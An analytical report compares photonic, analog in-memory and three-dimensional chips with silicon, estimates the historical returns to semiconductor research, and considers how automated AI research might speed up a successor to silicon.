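Most optical gates of the 1980s failed because they could not restore a weakened signal. *The physics of optical computing* (McMahon, 2023) explains that most current designs avoid this problem by using light only for analog multiplication and leaving logic to ordinary chips. Analog computers rarely achieve more than about 10 bits of precision, but many trained neural networks work well with 8 or fewer.

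The classic design is a mesh of Mach–Zehnder interferometers, which each work as follows:

1. The device splits a beam of light between two paths.
2. A heater or a voltage delays the light in one path by a fraction of a wavelength.
3. The paths rejoin. The delay determines how the light divides between two outputs, from all in one to all in the other.

A mesh of these devices can mix many beams in any fixed proportions that conserve their total energy. Any matrix is the product of a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, so two meshes with a row of attenuators between them can multiply by any matrix, up to an overall scale. Modulators set the input beams, and detectors measure the results.

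The main advantages of light in a chip are that many wavelengths can pass through one device at once and that very little energy turns into heat on the way. Speed matters less, since by McMahon's figures light in a silicon waveguide travels only about twice as fast as a signal in a chip's wires.

### What conversion costs

A photonic processor needs converters on both sides because the numbers begin and end as digital bits. An array N wide performs N² multiplications for N input and N output conversions. If each conversion uses energy E, the conversion energy per multiplication is 2E/N. An array 256 wide does 65,536 multiplications for 512 conversions, so at 1,000 femtojoules per conversion, the conversion energy is about 8 femtojoules per multiplication. For comparison, a figure in *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) for digital 8-bit arithmetic in an old 28-nanometre process works out to 200 femtojoules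 per operation.

The low figure applies when the weights stay in place. Loading a new matrix takes another N² conversions, which adds E/B per multiplication if the processor uses each matrix for B vectors. The values in the table are based on 1 picojoule per conversion.

| Array width | Femtojoules per multiplication, fixed weights | New weights every 1,000 vectors | New weights for every vector |
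|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 31 | 32 | 1,031 |
| 256 | 8 | 9 | 1,008 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 3 | 1,002 |

In attention, the step that relates each word to the others, a language model computes both of the matrices it multiplies as it runs, so an interferometer mesh would often need new settings. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) report in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* that a processor can take about 1.5 milliseconds to calculate the settings for a 12-by-12 matrix. In that time, a photonic core running at five billion cycles a second would lose 7.5 million cycles. They conclude that interferometer meshes are unsuited to attention.

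A wider array uses less energy per operation on conversion but loses more light. In Zhu and colleagues' formula, laser power is proportional to 10^(L/10), where L is the loss in decibels. If each interferometer loses 0.1 decibels, or about 2% of the light, a beam that crosses 256 of them needs about 360 times the laser power it would need without losses, and a beam that crosses 512 needs about 130,000 times. McMahon nevertheless thinks that arrays will probably have to be more than 10,000 wide to beat electronics at this task, once all the energy used to load data is included.

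### The two processors of 2025

In April 2025 *Nature* published papers on large photonic processors from two companies, Lightmatter and Lightelligence. Lightelligence's PACE uses only the brightness of the light, and Lightmatter moved the programmable weights to the electrical side of its processor, so neither is a classic mesh.

Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, describes how PACE works. Sixty-four inputs, each light or dark, pass through a 64-by-64 array of modulators. Electronics compare each sum with a threshold and feed the resulting zeros and ones back through the array until they stop changing. This suits optimisation problems made up of many linked yes-or-no choices.

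Accounts of PACE's speed disagree. Dumé reports that it solves such a problem in five nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best GPU systems. But a single pass takes a few nanoseconds, so a problem that needs many passes is unlikely to take only five. heise's *First light processors operate AI efficiently* gives the 500-fold figure as a comparison with smaller photonic circuits. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*, by Liu, Hua and colleagues at Lightelligence (2026), puts a pass at three nanoseconds and the advantage over GPUs at about a hundredfold.

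PACE's advantage is its short delay, because it completes a pass in three nanoseconds. At that rate it performs about 1.4 trillion multiplications a second, but Nvidia's H100 can perform hundreds of times as many.

Lightmatter's processor is closer to a general AI chip. It has four photonic cores, each 128 by 128, and performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second using 78 watts of electrical and 1.6 watts of optical power. Liu and colleagues report that, without retraining, it achieved 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit arithmetic on a standard test of small images. It did much worse on some language tasks. According to heise, its accuracy on natural-language questions was just under 30% of a conventional processor's.

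Mario Chemnitz, a photonics researcher at the University of Jena who was not involved, estimated for heise that Lightmatter's processor was three times as fast as Nvidia's older A100 and ten times as energy-efficient, with performance comparable to the H100. He added that the company had disclosed too little for a conclusive judgement. His estimate appears to use the GPUs' 32-bit speeds, since the H100 performs about 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second. AI programs mostly use lower precision, at which GPUs are far faster. McMahon puts the H100's peak at 4 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second on less than 1,000 watts, or at least 4 trillion per joule, though the peak is half as high if the chip does not skip zeros. Lightmatter's processor performs about 0.8 trillion per joule. Its 16-bit format makes the comparison inexact, but the tenfold advantage does not hold for the arithmetic that AI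 programs normally use.

Academic prototypes are much smaller. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a rack-mounted system with nine inputs and three outputs. *LightIN* describes a chip that multiplies 4-by-4 matrices at about 6.2 bits of precision. It uses 1,875 femtojoules per multiplication and addition, about 240 times the idealised figure for a 256-wide array.

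Zhu and colleagues simulated three kinds of photonic processor, including their converters, lasers and memory. The best design, a crossbar that modulates both sets of numbers at high speed, used less energy per operation than Nvidia's B200. Because Zhu helped to invent that design and the result is simulated, it needs an independent hardware test. In the other two designs, converters and other supporting electronics used much of the energy. *LightCode* (2025) simulated whole language models and found large energy savings but no gain in speed, probably because the photonic units were waiting for data.

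### From computing with light to communicating with it

Both companies now concentrate on optical links between chips. When Lightmatter introduced its processor in *A New Kind of Computer*, it said that the problem to solve today is connecting millions of chips. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that Lightmatter's recent products are overwhelmingly for communication.

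Lightelligence's revenue in the first half of 2026 included 60.7 million yuan from optical links and 19.1 million from optical computing, according to 杨 (2026) in *曦智科技上市后首次半年报*. Computing revenue had roughly quadrupled in a year, growing slightly faster than revenue from links, but the company spent 349 million yuan on research and made a loss. Its newer PACE 2 card has a 128-by-128 array, and Lightelligence's *Company Profile* describes the card as the first use of optical computing in complex commercial models.

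Optical links are an easier market than photonic computing because a receiver only has to distinguish light from dark, while an analog multiplier has to distinguish hundreds of levels. Links could eventually help photonic computing too. McMahon points out that if data already travels between processors as light, electronic processors also have to convert it, so conversion is no longer a disadvantage only for optical ones.

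In November 2026 the company Q.ANT demonstrated a language model running on a photonic processor paired with an AMD GPU. *Q.ANT brings Fourier transforms into light* (Peddie, 2026) reports that commercial systems combining two generations of the company's processors are due in the second half of 2027. Q.ANT's software moves selected operations to the photonic processor and leaves the rest to the GPU, so here too the photonic hardware complements silicon logic.

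### Multiplying inside the memory

An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, which is a measure of how easily current flows through it. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell equals the voltage across it times its conductance. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents flowing into the same wire add up. For example, 0.2 volts across a cell of 10 microsiemens produces 2 microamps, and 0.1 volts across one of 30 microsiemens produces 3, so the wire they share carries 5 microamps. The circuit has done two multiplications and an addition without moving the weights. Designers represent negative weights with pairs of cells whose currents they subtract. Other chips use SRAM cells and add electric charges instead of currents.

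The energy savings within the array can be large. *SMART-AIMC* (2026) describes analog addition as about ten times as energy-efficient as a digital approach. *IMC-CLINIC* cites an analog accelerator that performs 128 trillion 8-bit-equivalent operations per joule, against 5 trillion for a digital circuit with the same voltage and feature size. This 26-fold difference is a best case, because the figures come from separate papers published six years apart and the digital figure covers only an arithmetic circuit.

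### Why each bit of precision is expensive

The output converter limits precision. Suppose a column adds 256 products of 4-bit inputs and 4-bit weights. The largest product is 15 × 15, or 225, so the total can reach 57,600. An 8-bit converter divides that range into 256 steps of 225, so one step is as large as the largest product, and many small contributions are lost to rounding.

Most totals are well below the maximum, so designers can spread the converter's steps over a narrower range. Lightmatter does this by amplifying the analog signal before conversion and dividing the result afterwards. The converter can then register smaller differences, but unusually large totals exceed its range.

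Each extra bit of precision requires an analog-to-digital converter to distinguish voltages half as far apart. At low precision, this roughly doubles the energy per conversion. At high precision, where thermal noise is the limit, *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) notes that the energy quadruples. The square of the noise voltage on a capacitor is proportional to kT/C, so halving the noise takes four times the capacitance and four times the energy to charge it. Going from 8 to 12 bits therefore multiplies the converter's energy by between 16 and 256. The same increase multiplies the energy of digital multiplication by only about 2.25, because that energy grows roughly with the square of the number of bits.

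Designers can also split numbers into slices with fewer bits. *LightMat-HP* (2026) describes a photonic system that splits each 10-bit number into two 5-bit halves, multiplies the four pairs with light and adds the results digitally. This avoids the need for a high-precision converter, but the number of analog multiplications grows with the square of the number of slices, much as digital circuitry does.

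### Analog chips in practice

Engineers have run real programs on analog chips. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a 2023 speech-recognition chip and a 14-nanometre chip that ran ALBERT, a small language model. Larger models are harder to run. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) list noise, imprecise converters and the limited number of conductance levels in each cell as sources of error. They keep a model's original weights fixed in the analog arrays and train a small set of added weights to adapt it to new tasks and to the hardware's flaws. They also reshape the inputs to reduce errors in the analog multiplication, which improved training under noise for models with one billion and eight billion weights.

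*Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026) finds that, when the whole system is counted, analog accelerators use more energy per operation than digital ones because of their converters. TSMC researchers' comparison of in-memory chips also favoured digital designs. These comparisons deserve more weight than figures for the array alone, because a buyer pays for the whole system.

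The commercial record is weak. The American company Mythic, whose chips compute in flash memory cells, ran out of money in November 2022 after raising about $160 million. Investors revived it with $13 million the following year. Mythic had to find customers while digital AI chips were improving quickly, though other factors may also have contributed to its failure.

Even a large saving on arithmetic has a limited effect if a computer spends much of its energy elsewhere. If arithmetic takes a share f of the energy and becomes s times cheaper, the whole task improves by a factor of

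1 / (1 − f + f/s)

A 26-fold improvement to half of a workload yields an overall gain of only 1.9-fold. Lightmatter itself says that moving data in AI takes at least as much energy and time as computation.

### Bonded stacks and layers grown in place

Memory speed often limits a language model more than arithmetic does. A model with eight billion one-byte weights must read all of them to produce each word or part of a word. The H100 reads its memory at about 3.35 terabytes a second, so this takes 2.4 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 8 microseconds at peak speed, 300 times less. A chip serving many users at once can use each read of the weights for all of them, but it must still read each user's attention data separately.

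Manufacturers already stack memory chips and connect them with small solder bumps and copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias. AI chips such as the H100 sit beside such stacks, which are called high-bandwidth memory. Bandwidth rises quickly as the connections get closer together. Bumps 40 micrometres apart give 625 connections per square millimetre, while connections one micrometre apart would give a million.

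Monolithic three-dimensional chips are meant to have connections at least that dense. Manufacturers build each layer of devices directly on the finished layer below instead of bonding separate chips. *Cross-Layer Design of Vector-Symbolic Computing* (2025) notes that the connections between such layers can be much denser than through-silicon vias. *Memory Wall is not gone* (2026) adds that signals travel only a few microns, which saves time and energy. But it also says that the memories used in the upper layers keep most of their usual disadvantages, so a chip still needs other kinds of memory.

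The upper layers are difficult to build because good silicon transistors normally need steps at close to 1,000°C, but the wiring underneath tolerates only about 400°C. Researchers therefore use materials that they can deposit at lower temperatures. *200 mm Wafer-Scale Monolithic 3D Integration of Atomic Layer-Deposited Oxide Semiconductors* (2026) describes indium oxide transistors on full-size silicon wafers, with logic and memory in four connected layers. The paper also presents a design for a language-model accelerator that uses this technology, but its gains are projections that still need to be confirmed on larger hardware.

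The strongest hardware result came in December 2025 from Stanford University, three other universities and the American chipmaker SkyWater. Their chip stacks memory and carbon-nanotube transistors above silicon, and SkyWater made it in a commercial factory. In the team's own tests, it performed about four times as well as a comparable flat chip. In simulations, taller versions performed up to twelve times as well on AI tasks. Both the stacked and flat chips used the same older manufacturing process, so the test shows the benefit of stacking but not an advantage over a modern GPU.

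### Heat, yield and the cost of a layer

Stacked layers share one cooling surface. An H100 gives off about 700 watts from roughly eight square centimetres, or nearly 90 watts per square centimetre. Four such layers in a stack would give off about 350 watts per square centimetre. Memory produces much less heat than logic, so it is easier to stack memory on logic than logic on logic.

A monolithic chip also fails if any of its layers fails, whereas makers of bonded stacks can test each chip before joining them. Suppose each extra layer costs half as much as the first, c = 0.5, and each layer works with probability y. For a chip with k layers,

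cost per layer = [1 + (k − 1) × c] / (k × y^k)

| Layers | Cost per layer with 98% yield | Cost per layer with 90% yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 1.31 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 2.87 |

A stack has a cheapest size, as on Moore's cost curve for components, and that size increases as yield improves. Even with perfect yield, the cost per layer never falls below 0.5, so stacking could at most halve the cost of a transistor. To go on making transistors cheaper, manufacturers would have to keep reducing the cost of adding a layer. They have done this for flash memory by depositing hundreds of layers and cutting holes through many at once. This is harder for logic because each layer needs its own complex pattern.

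### Transistors made of nanotubes and thin sheets

Carbon nanotubes and sheets a few atoms thick could replace silicon in ordinary flat chips or supply transistors for the upper layers of three-dimensional chips. The second use is easier to justify because the new materials would only have to outperform whatever else manufacturers can make in those layers at low temperature, rather than the best silicon transistors.

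In April 2025 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a small processor with 5,900 transistors made of molybdenum disulphide, a sheet material. Nanotubes are closer to production than sheet materials. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025), a review, cites work on making nanotube transistors in commercial silicon factories. It also cites a 2024 paper on stopping factory-made nanotube transistors from drifting when exposed to air and voltage, a problem for products that must last for years.

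Lightmatter, which competes with nanotube developers, argues that nanotubes could at most double the efficiency of computation, because about half of the energy goes into charging the wires between transistors. That limit holds only if the wires and their voltage stay the same. Running at 0.5 volts instead of 0.7 would halve the wires' energy use. Afzalian's simulations suggest that nanotubes could work at a lower voltage than silicon, and stacking would also shorten the wires.

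### How the candidates compare

Photonic processors would be a new paradigm for multiplication, but they rely on silicon for everything else. Analog in-memory and three-dimensional chips are sub-paradigms when they use the devices and methods of existing chip factories. All three benefit from much of the experience gained in making silicon chips when they are produced in those factories, which shortens the catch-up period implied by Wright's law.

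| | Photonic processors | Analog in-memory chips | Three-dimensional chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain claimed | about 100-fold shorter delay on some optimisation problems (maker) | about 26-fold in energy, arithmetic only | up to 12-fold on AI tasks (simulated by the developers) |
| Gain measured on a whole task | none established over current GPUs on AI tasks | none established; system comparisons favour digital | about 4-fold over a flat chip of the same generation (developers' test) |
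| Maturity in December 2026 | early products; optical links sell better | test chips and small firms | bonded memory in mass production; monolithic logic in prototypes |
| Room to improve | more wavelengths and wider arrays, limited by loss and precision | better converters and cells, limited by noise | far denser connections, limited by heat and cost per layer |
| Role | complement | complement | complement; nanotubes could become a substitute |

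Size also limits photonic processors. Each of Lightmatter's cores covers about 350 square millimetres and holds 16,384 multipliers, so one multiplier and its supporting circuits take up as much room as two million average H100 transistors. McMahon estimates that photonic components are packed about a ten-thousandth as densely as transistors. Using many wavelengths makes up part of the difference, but the components cannot shrink far below the wavelength of light.

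Both photonic and analog chips have benefited from AI's move to lower precision. If converter precision falls as much as the precision of the numbers, going from 8 to 4 bits cuts conversion energy 16-fold but the energy of digital multiplication only about fourfold. Going from 4 to 2 bits cuts both about fourfold, so photonic and analog chips gain no further advantage over digital ones. Lightmatter notes that some AI programs already use 4-bit numbers, which means much of this gain has already been made.

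## Measured returns to chip research, 2017 to 2026

Photonic, analog and three-dimensional chips are too new for anyone to know how quickly they improve as research on them grows. Ordinary silicon chips have a much longer record, and in 2017 Bloom and colleagues estimated how much research had gone into Moore's Law between 1971 and 2014. Their figures are the best available basis for estimating r in computing hardware.

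### How the study counts research effort

Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment around the world. Many firms also made other products, so the economists used patents to estimate how much of the spending was on semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with a bachelor's degree or more. The result is the number of such people the money could have hired, although some of the money was spent on equipment.

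Dividing research spending by wages converts it into a number of people. Researchers' pay rises as the economy grows, so a team of constant size costs more each year even after inflation. Adjusting for inflation alone would have made a constant team look like a growing one. Dividing by wages also gives less weight to less able researchers, provided companies pay them less.

The economists measured output by the number of transistors on a processor, which they assumed doubled every two years. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, so research productivity fell 18-fold. They call this output chip density, but processors also became larger, so the number of transistors per unit of area rose by less.

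### From an 18-fold rise to r

In the growth equation with λ = 1, research effort has to rise in proportion to A^β to keep growth constant. The 43 years contain 21.5 doublings, so

2^(21.5 × β) = 18

β = log₂ 18 ÷ 21.5 = 4.17 ÷ 21.5 = 0.19

r = 1/β = 21.5 ÷ 4.17 = 5.2

Allowing for duplicated work hardly changes r. To make this allowance, Bloom and colleagues also tried λ = 0.75, which reduces the fall in research productivity from 6.8% to 5.1% a year. This gives β = 0.15, so r = λ/β is still about 5.

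The choice of firms matters more. The table applies the same calculation to the study's alternative counts.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's semiconductor share, judged by patents | 8-fold | 0.14 | 7.2 |
| The same, with half weight for conglomerates and some newer firms | 11-fold | 0.16 | 6.2 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| All research by chip firms, with half weight for conglomerates and some newer firms | 26-fold | 0.22 | 4.6 |
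| Intel and AMD only | 352-fold | 0.39 | 2.5 |

The last row is misleading because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Counting just two firms that started small makes research effort seem to grow from almost nothing. Even so, r stays well above 1.

### Falling productivity with high returns

With β = 0.19, each doubling of the transistor count takes 2^0.19, or about 1.14, times as much research as the one before. This multiple is above 1, so returns diminish, but r is still above 1, as it is whenever the multiple is below 2, and here it is far below.

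Other fields have much steeper diminishing returns. For technology across the US economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.4, so each doubling takes about ten times as much research as the last. For corn yields, β is between 4.5 and 7.2.

Research productivity nevertheless halved faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, in about 10 years instead of 13, because chips went through far more doublings in that time. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept paying for more research because better chips were useful in so many products.

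In the chip technology feedback loop, each doubling would double the supply of research, while the next doubling would need only 14% more research than the last. Each doubling would therefore take about 57% as long as the one before, until chips neared their ceiling.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, start from an r of about 5 for computation per dollar. They reduce this to 3 because AI might supply the human thinking in hardware research but not the laboratories, and they assume that thinking makes up 60% of the inputs. They then double r to 6 because better chips also allow developers to train more capable AI. They lower it to about 4 because easy discoveries run out, and somewhat further because silicon may be near its limits. They call this a rough research note, and put the chance that the loop would accelerate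 by itself at about 65%.

### Whether exponential growth is the right baseline

The economist DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, found it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. An early draft of the study had reported a 25-fold rise in research effort. DeLong pointed out that chip density had doubled 25 times over the same period, making chips about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would therefore add 32 million times as much density as the first, with only 25 times as many researchers. By that measure, each researcher had become more than a million times as productive.

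Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The objection does not affect r, which is a ratio of doublings. DeLong's own figures give an r of 5.4. Both β and r would have been 1 if each researcher had always added the same absolute amount of density, so chips did far better than linear progress.

In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy explains why economists expected a constant number of researchers to produce exponential growth. Their models assume that a fixed quantity of research resources produces a fixed number of innovations. Those resources include computers and laboratory equipment, which improve as the economy grows, so the same number of people can achieve more each year. An essay on the blog Nintil acknowledges that it has no good explanation for why problems should become harder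 faster than tools improve. The growth equation doesn't explain this either, because β measures only the net effect.

### Other counts and other measures

The same essay also questions which firms belong in the count. Intel spent far more on research than any other chip company, and its spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while AMD's rose 2.4-fold. Yet after 2016 AMD's processors improved much more than Intel's in a speed test. Intel might therefore have become worse at research without ideas becoming harder to find in general. However, AMD could draw on what Intel had already learned, and it relies on TSMC to manufacture its chips.

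The essay repeats the count with only TSMC and the equipment makers, to separate shrinking transistors from designing processors. Their research effort rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. Nintil treats this as agreeing with the study's lowest count, but the eightfold rise in that count took 43 years rather than 20. With ten doublings in 20 years, the new count gives a β of 0.30 and an r of 3.3. This r may be too low, because TSMC was still young in 1995 and its research budget was growing from a small base.

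Some research has aims other than adding transistors, such as saving power. Clancy calculates that research productivity would have stayed constant only if the share of research aimed at transistor counts had fallen from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015, which is hard to believe. A smaller fall is plausible and would raise r. If the share fell to 50%, relevant research grew only ninefold and r was 6.8.

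Returns vary more over time when measured by price-performance than by transistor counts. If research effort grew by 6.8% a year throughout, the 74% annual growth in price-performance that Nordhaus found for 1985–1995 would imply an r of about 11, and his 22% for the previous decade an r of about 3. Coyle and Hampton's 3% a year for CPUs after 2015 would imply 0.4, and Epoch AI's 40% for recent AI chips about 6. These are not proper estimates, because the formula assumes steady growth and the study's research series ends in 2014. They show that an r of 5 is a long-run average, and that the recent return for CPU buyers has been much lower.

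The newest challenge, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), followed patents at all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research rose, and the link between a firm's patent growth and its labour productivity growth stayed fairly steady, but firms' average growth after allowing for patents declined. This suggests that slower growth does not come from a shortage of ideas. It would not change r for chips, because r compares research directly with performance.

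### A series with no change of paradigm

The study begins in 1971, ten years after the first chips went on sale, and every processor in it is an integrated circuit. So it can show how returns decline within a paradigm, but not whether a new paradigm resets them.

Testing whether a new kind of hardware restores the returns to research would require yearly figures for research spending on tubes, transistors and chips separately, from well before each change to well after it. Those figures would also have to include a fair share of the radar, telephone and materials research that computer makers used. The other data needed already exist, since Nordhaus provides growth rates and Bloom and colleagues' wage data go back to 1939.

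The growth equation shows how much research growth would rule out a reset. Price-performance improved almost equally fast in 1945–1955 and 1955–1965, at 45% and 43% a year, and doubled about 6.3 times between the midpoints of these decades. With β = 0.19 and no reset, this progress would have required about 2.2 times as much research in the second decade as in the first. If research grew by less than that, transistors made research more productive than the old trend predicts. For the integrated circuit, comparing 1955–1965 with 1965–1975, the threshold is about 1.8 times. Both thresholds assume that price-performance has the same β as transistor counts.

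The surviving evidence points to growth well above these thresholds. American investment in computing equipment rose about a hundredfold between 1953 and 1961, and Noyce's estimate for chips also suggests rapid growth. But neither is a yearly series of research spending. Company accounts alone could not provide one, because the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that government supplied roughly three-quarters of the funding for the early computer field.

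### Counting the same innovations twice

Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers adopted CMOS, strained silicon, high-k insulators, fin-shaped transistors and several generations of lithography, and the 21.5 doublings already include the resulting progress. A forecast that uses an r of 5.2 therefore assumes that engineers will keep finding sub-paradigms of similar size as research grows. Adding a gain for nanosheets or stacked transistors would count such innovations twice.

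Suppose sub-paradigms supplied 5 of the 21.5 doublings. If they stopped appearing, another 18-fold rise in research would produce only 16.5 doublings, and r would fall to 4.0. A forecaster who added five doublings to the historical 21.5 would expect 26.5. That forecast would be 32 times too high if sub-paradigms kept appearing at their old rate, and about 1,000 times too high if they stopped.

Sub-paradigms could have contributed much more than five doublings. Nobody can cleanly separate their contribution from that of shrinking, because later shrinking often depended on them. Research budgets include money spent on failures, so the measured r already reflects a normal number of dead ends.

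Forecasters can make the same mistake in the other direction. Davidson and colleagues lower r partly because researchers have already made the easiest discoveries, but β already accounts for research becoming harder. In the growth equation, r stays constant even as research productivity falls. A lower r makes sense if silicon is near its ceiling or if new sub-paradigms bring smaller gains. The second seems true, since TSMC's N2 process increased density by only about a fifth of a doubling.

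The series includes no change of paradigm, so such a change could add to the measured returns, but the data cannot be used to estimate by how much.

### Growth models in which new paradigms renew opportunity

Economists have built models in which large discoveries create opportunities and smaller improvements use them up. *Long Waves and Short Waves* (Jovanovic and Rob, 1990) models researchers who weigh the prospect of a major discovery against the chance of successfully refining an old one. Their choice depends on what they believe about undiscovered technologies and on how much a new discovery costs compared with a refinement. The model predicts a timely successor to silicon only if the cost of finding one rises more slowly than the cost of improving silicon.

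Olsson (2001), in *Why Does Technology Advance in Cycles?*, argues that radical innovation is expensive and risky, so it is profitable only when small improvements have nearly exhausted the existing opportunities and profits have fallen. Olsson finds some support for this in economic growth data, but the history of computing fits the claim badly. Texas Instruments was still making good profits on transistors while its early chip business lost money. The model does allow for unplanned discoveries, such as the accident that produced the first transistor. Olsson (2005), in *Technological Opportunity and Growth*, accordingly treats opportunity as a resource that runs out in the short run but is renewable in the long run.

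*Technological opportunity, long-run growth, and convergence* uses a similar model, in which radical innovations renew technological opportunity without directly raising productivity. Steady growth requires their returns to be at least as large as those of incremental innovations. In practice, a paradigm change can also bring an immediate gain, as the transistor did by raising energy efficiency roughly ninefold.

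A simple calculation shows why the cost of radical innovation matters. Suppose that each new paradigm fully restarts returns and allows 20 doublings, but costs c times as much to find as the last. Eventually the search for new paradigms becomes the main expense. Cumulative research then grows c-fold with each one, so

r = 20 ÷ log₂ c

If c is 16, r is 5, about the same as for silicon since 1971. New paradigms would therefore improve on silicon's past returns only if each cost less than 16 times as much to find as the one before. If silicon is close to its ceiling, paradigms that cost more than this could still be worth finding, because the alternative would be almost no progress.

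Nobody knows the value of c for computing. Bloom and colleagues note a related gap in their evidence. Research on entirely new technologies could be as productive as ever if the amount of it had stayed constant and all the growth in research had gone into existing technologies. They think this is unlikely for the economy as a whole, because no growth model explains why the search for new technologies would stay the same size as the population grew. It is more plausible for chips, since research on silicon grew 18-fold in 43 years, while IBM's Josephson project had about 125 people at its peak. No comparable data series exists for research on silicon's rivals.

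## Whether automated research could find a new paradigm, 2023 to 2026

Companies have funded relatively little research on alternatives to silicon. If AI systems could do this research cheaply, there could be far more of it. Whether a successor would then arrive sooner depends on how much of the usual delay comes from a shortage of thinking and how much from slow experiments and factories.

### How much room there is

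Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, considers a chip technology feedback loop in which AI does all the thinking in chip research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and the lithography machine maker ASML. They estimate a 65% chance that this loop would accelerate by itself, and a 75% chance that it would accelerate in combination with AI's improvements to its own software. Both figures exclude human obstacles such as regulation.

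The loop could accelerate and still end early. Forethought estimates that chips could improve by about two orders of magnitude within the present paradigm, and by about six in total if they approached Landauer's limit. The first estimate is close to Ho and colleagues' 207-fold ceiling for CMOS. The second is less certain because it assumes that a chip erases very few bits per operation.

At r = 5, a hundredfold improvement in performance (6.6 doublings) takes only 6.6/5, or 1.3, doublings of cumulative research. A million-fold improvement (19.9 doublings) takes only about four. These figures depend strongly on r, as the table shows.

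| r | Rise in cumulative research for a 100-fold improvement | For a million-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5-fold | 16-fold |
| 3 | 4.6-fold | 100-fold |
| 2 | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 1 | 100-fold | a million-fold |

The figures for a hundredfold improvement are somewhat low, because progress slows near a ceiling. If the growth equation includes the ceiling factor, with r = 5 and a ceiling 100 times above today's chips, reaching even 90% of the ceiling takes about 3.5 times the research done so far. A more serious weakness is that the last column applies a rate of return measured on silicon to technologies that nobody has built.

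Research effort on chips grew by about 6.8% a year between 1971 and 2014. At that rate, all past research adds up to about 15 years of work at the latest level. Raising the total 2.5-fold would take another 22 years at that level, and raising it 16-fold would take 218. If AI immediately raised research effort tenfold and kept it there, silicon's remaining room would last a little over two years, and the other four orders of magnitude would take about 20 more.

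### Whether thinking can replace experiments

That calculation assumes that laboratories expand tenfold as well. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, make a different assumption, that plenty of one input can always make up for a lack of another. In their model, economic growth becomes explosive if

0.5·f_A + f_Y + f_S + 5·f_h > 1

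Each f is the share of work that AI does in general research (A), goods production (Y), software research (S) or hardware research (h). The 5 is the value of r for hardware, so automating slightly more than 20% of hardware research would be enough, even if AI did nothing else. According to the slides, the model leaves out bottlenecks and the time needed to build things.

Two simple formulas show how much the assumption matters. Set today's thinking and experiments both at 1, and give thinking a weight of 60%, the share that Forethought uses for hardware research. If the two can replace each other,

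research = thinking^0.6 × experiments^0.4

Ten times as much thinking then produces about four times as much research, and a thousand times as much produces 63 times. If each instead needs the other,

research = 2 ÷ (1/thinking + 1/experiments)

Ten times as much thinking now produces only 1.8 times as much research, and no amount of thinking can more than double the research. With ten times as much thinking, silicon's remaining room for improvement would last about six years under the first formula and about twelve under the second.

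### A timeline for a new paradigm

A new paradigm begins as an idea for a device. Researchers build single devices to test the idea. Process engineers then fit the device into a long sequence of manufacturing steps, until billions of copies work on one chip. Finally, a company builds or converts a factory and increases its output.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists how long six improvements to silicon chips took to go from first prototype to volume production. The times range from about 12 years for strained silicon to about 40 for hafnium-based gate insulators (counting from experiments with other metal oxides in 1967). The median is about 24 years. Chipmakers delayed some of these improvements because they did not need them yet, so the median may overstate the time required. But all six were sub-paradigms, and a new paradigm would require more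 changes.

The table divides 24 years among the four stages. The division is only an illustration.

| Stage | Thinking now (years) | Experiments and building now (years) | Total with thinking 10 times faster | Total with laboratory experiments also 3 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Device experiments | 2 | 6 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Process integration | 1 | 7 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
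| Factory | 1 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Total | 6 | 18 | 18.6 | 9.9 |

Making thinking ten times faster would shorten the whole process by less than a quarter, and even instant thinking would leave 18 years. Making experiments three times faster as well would cut the total to about ten years, half of it spent on the factory.

Faster thinking could therefore exhaust silicon before a replacement is ready. Silicon would run out of room to improve in six to twelve years, while a device that is only an idea today would take almost 19 years. A device that already works in the laboratory would take about 12, since only process integration and the factory would remain. Carbon nanotube transistors are roughly at that stage.

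Forethought replies that the slowest parts of chip research contribute little to progress. It expects chip design and lithography to matter more than basic materials science, and expects improving AI to shorten the delays. This argument is reasonable for silicon chips, because engineers already understand the materials, but less convincing for a new paradigm that would depend much more on materials science.

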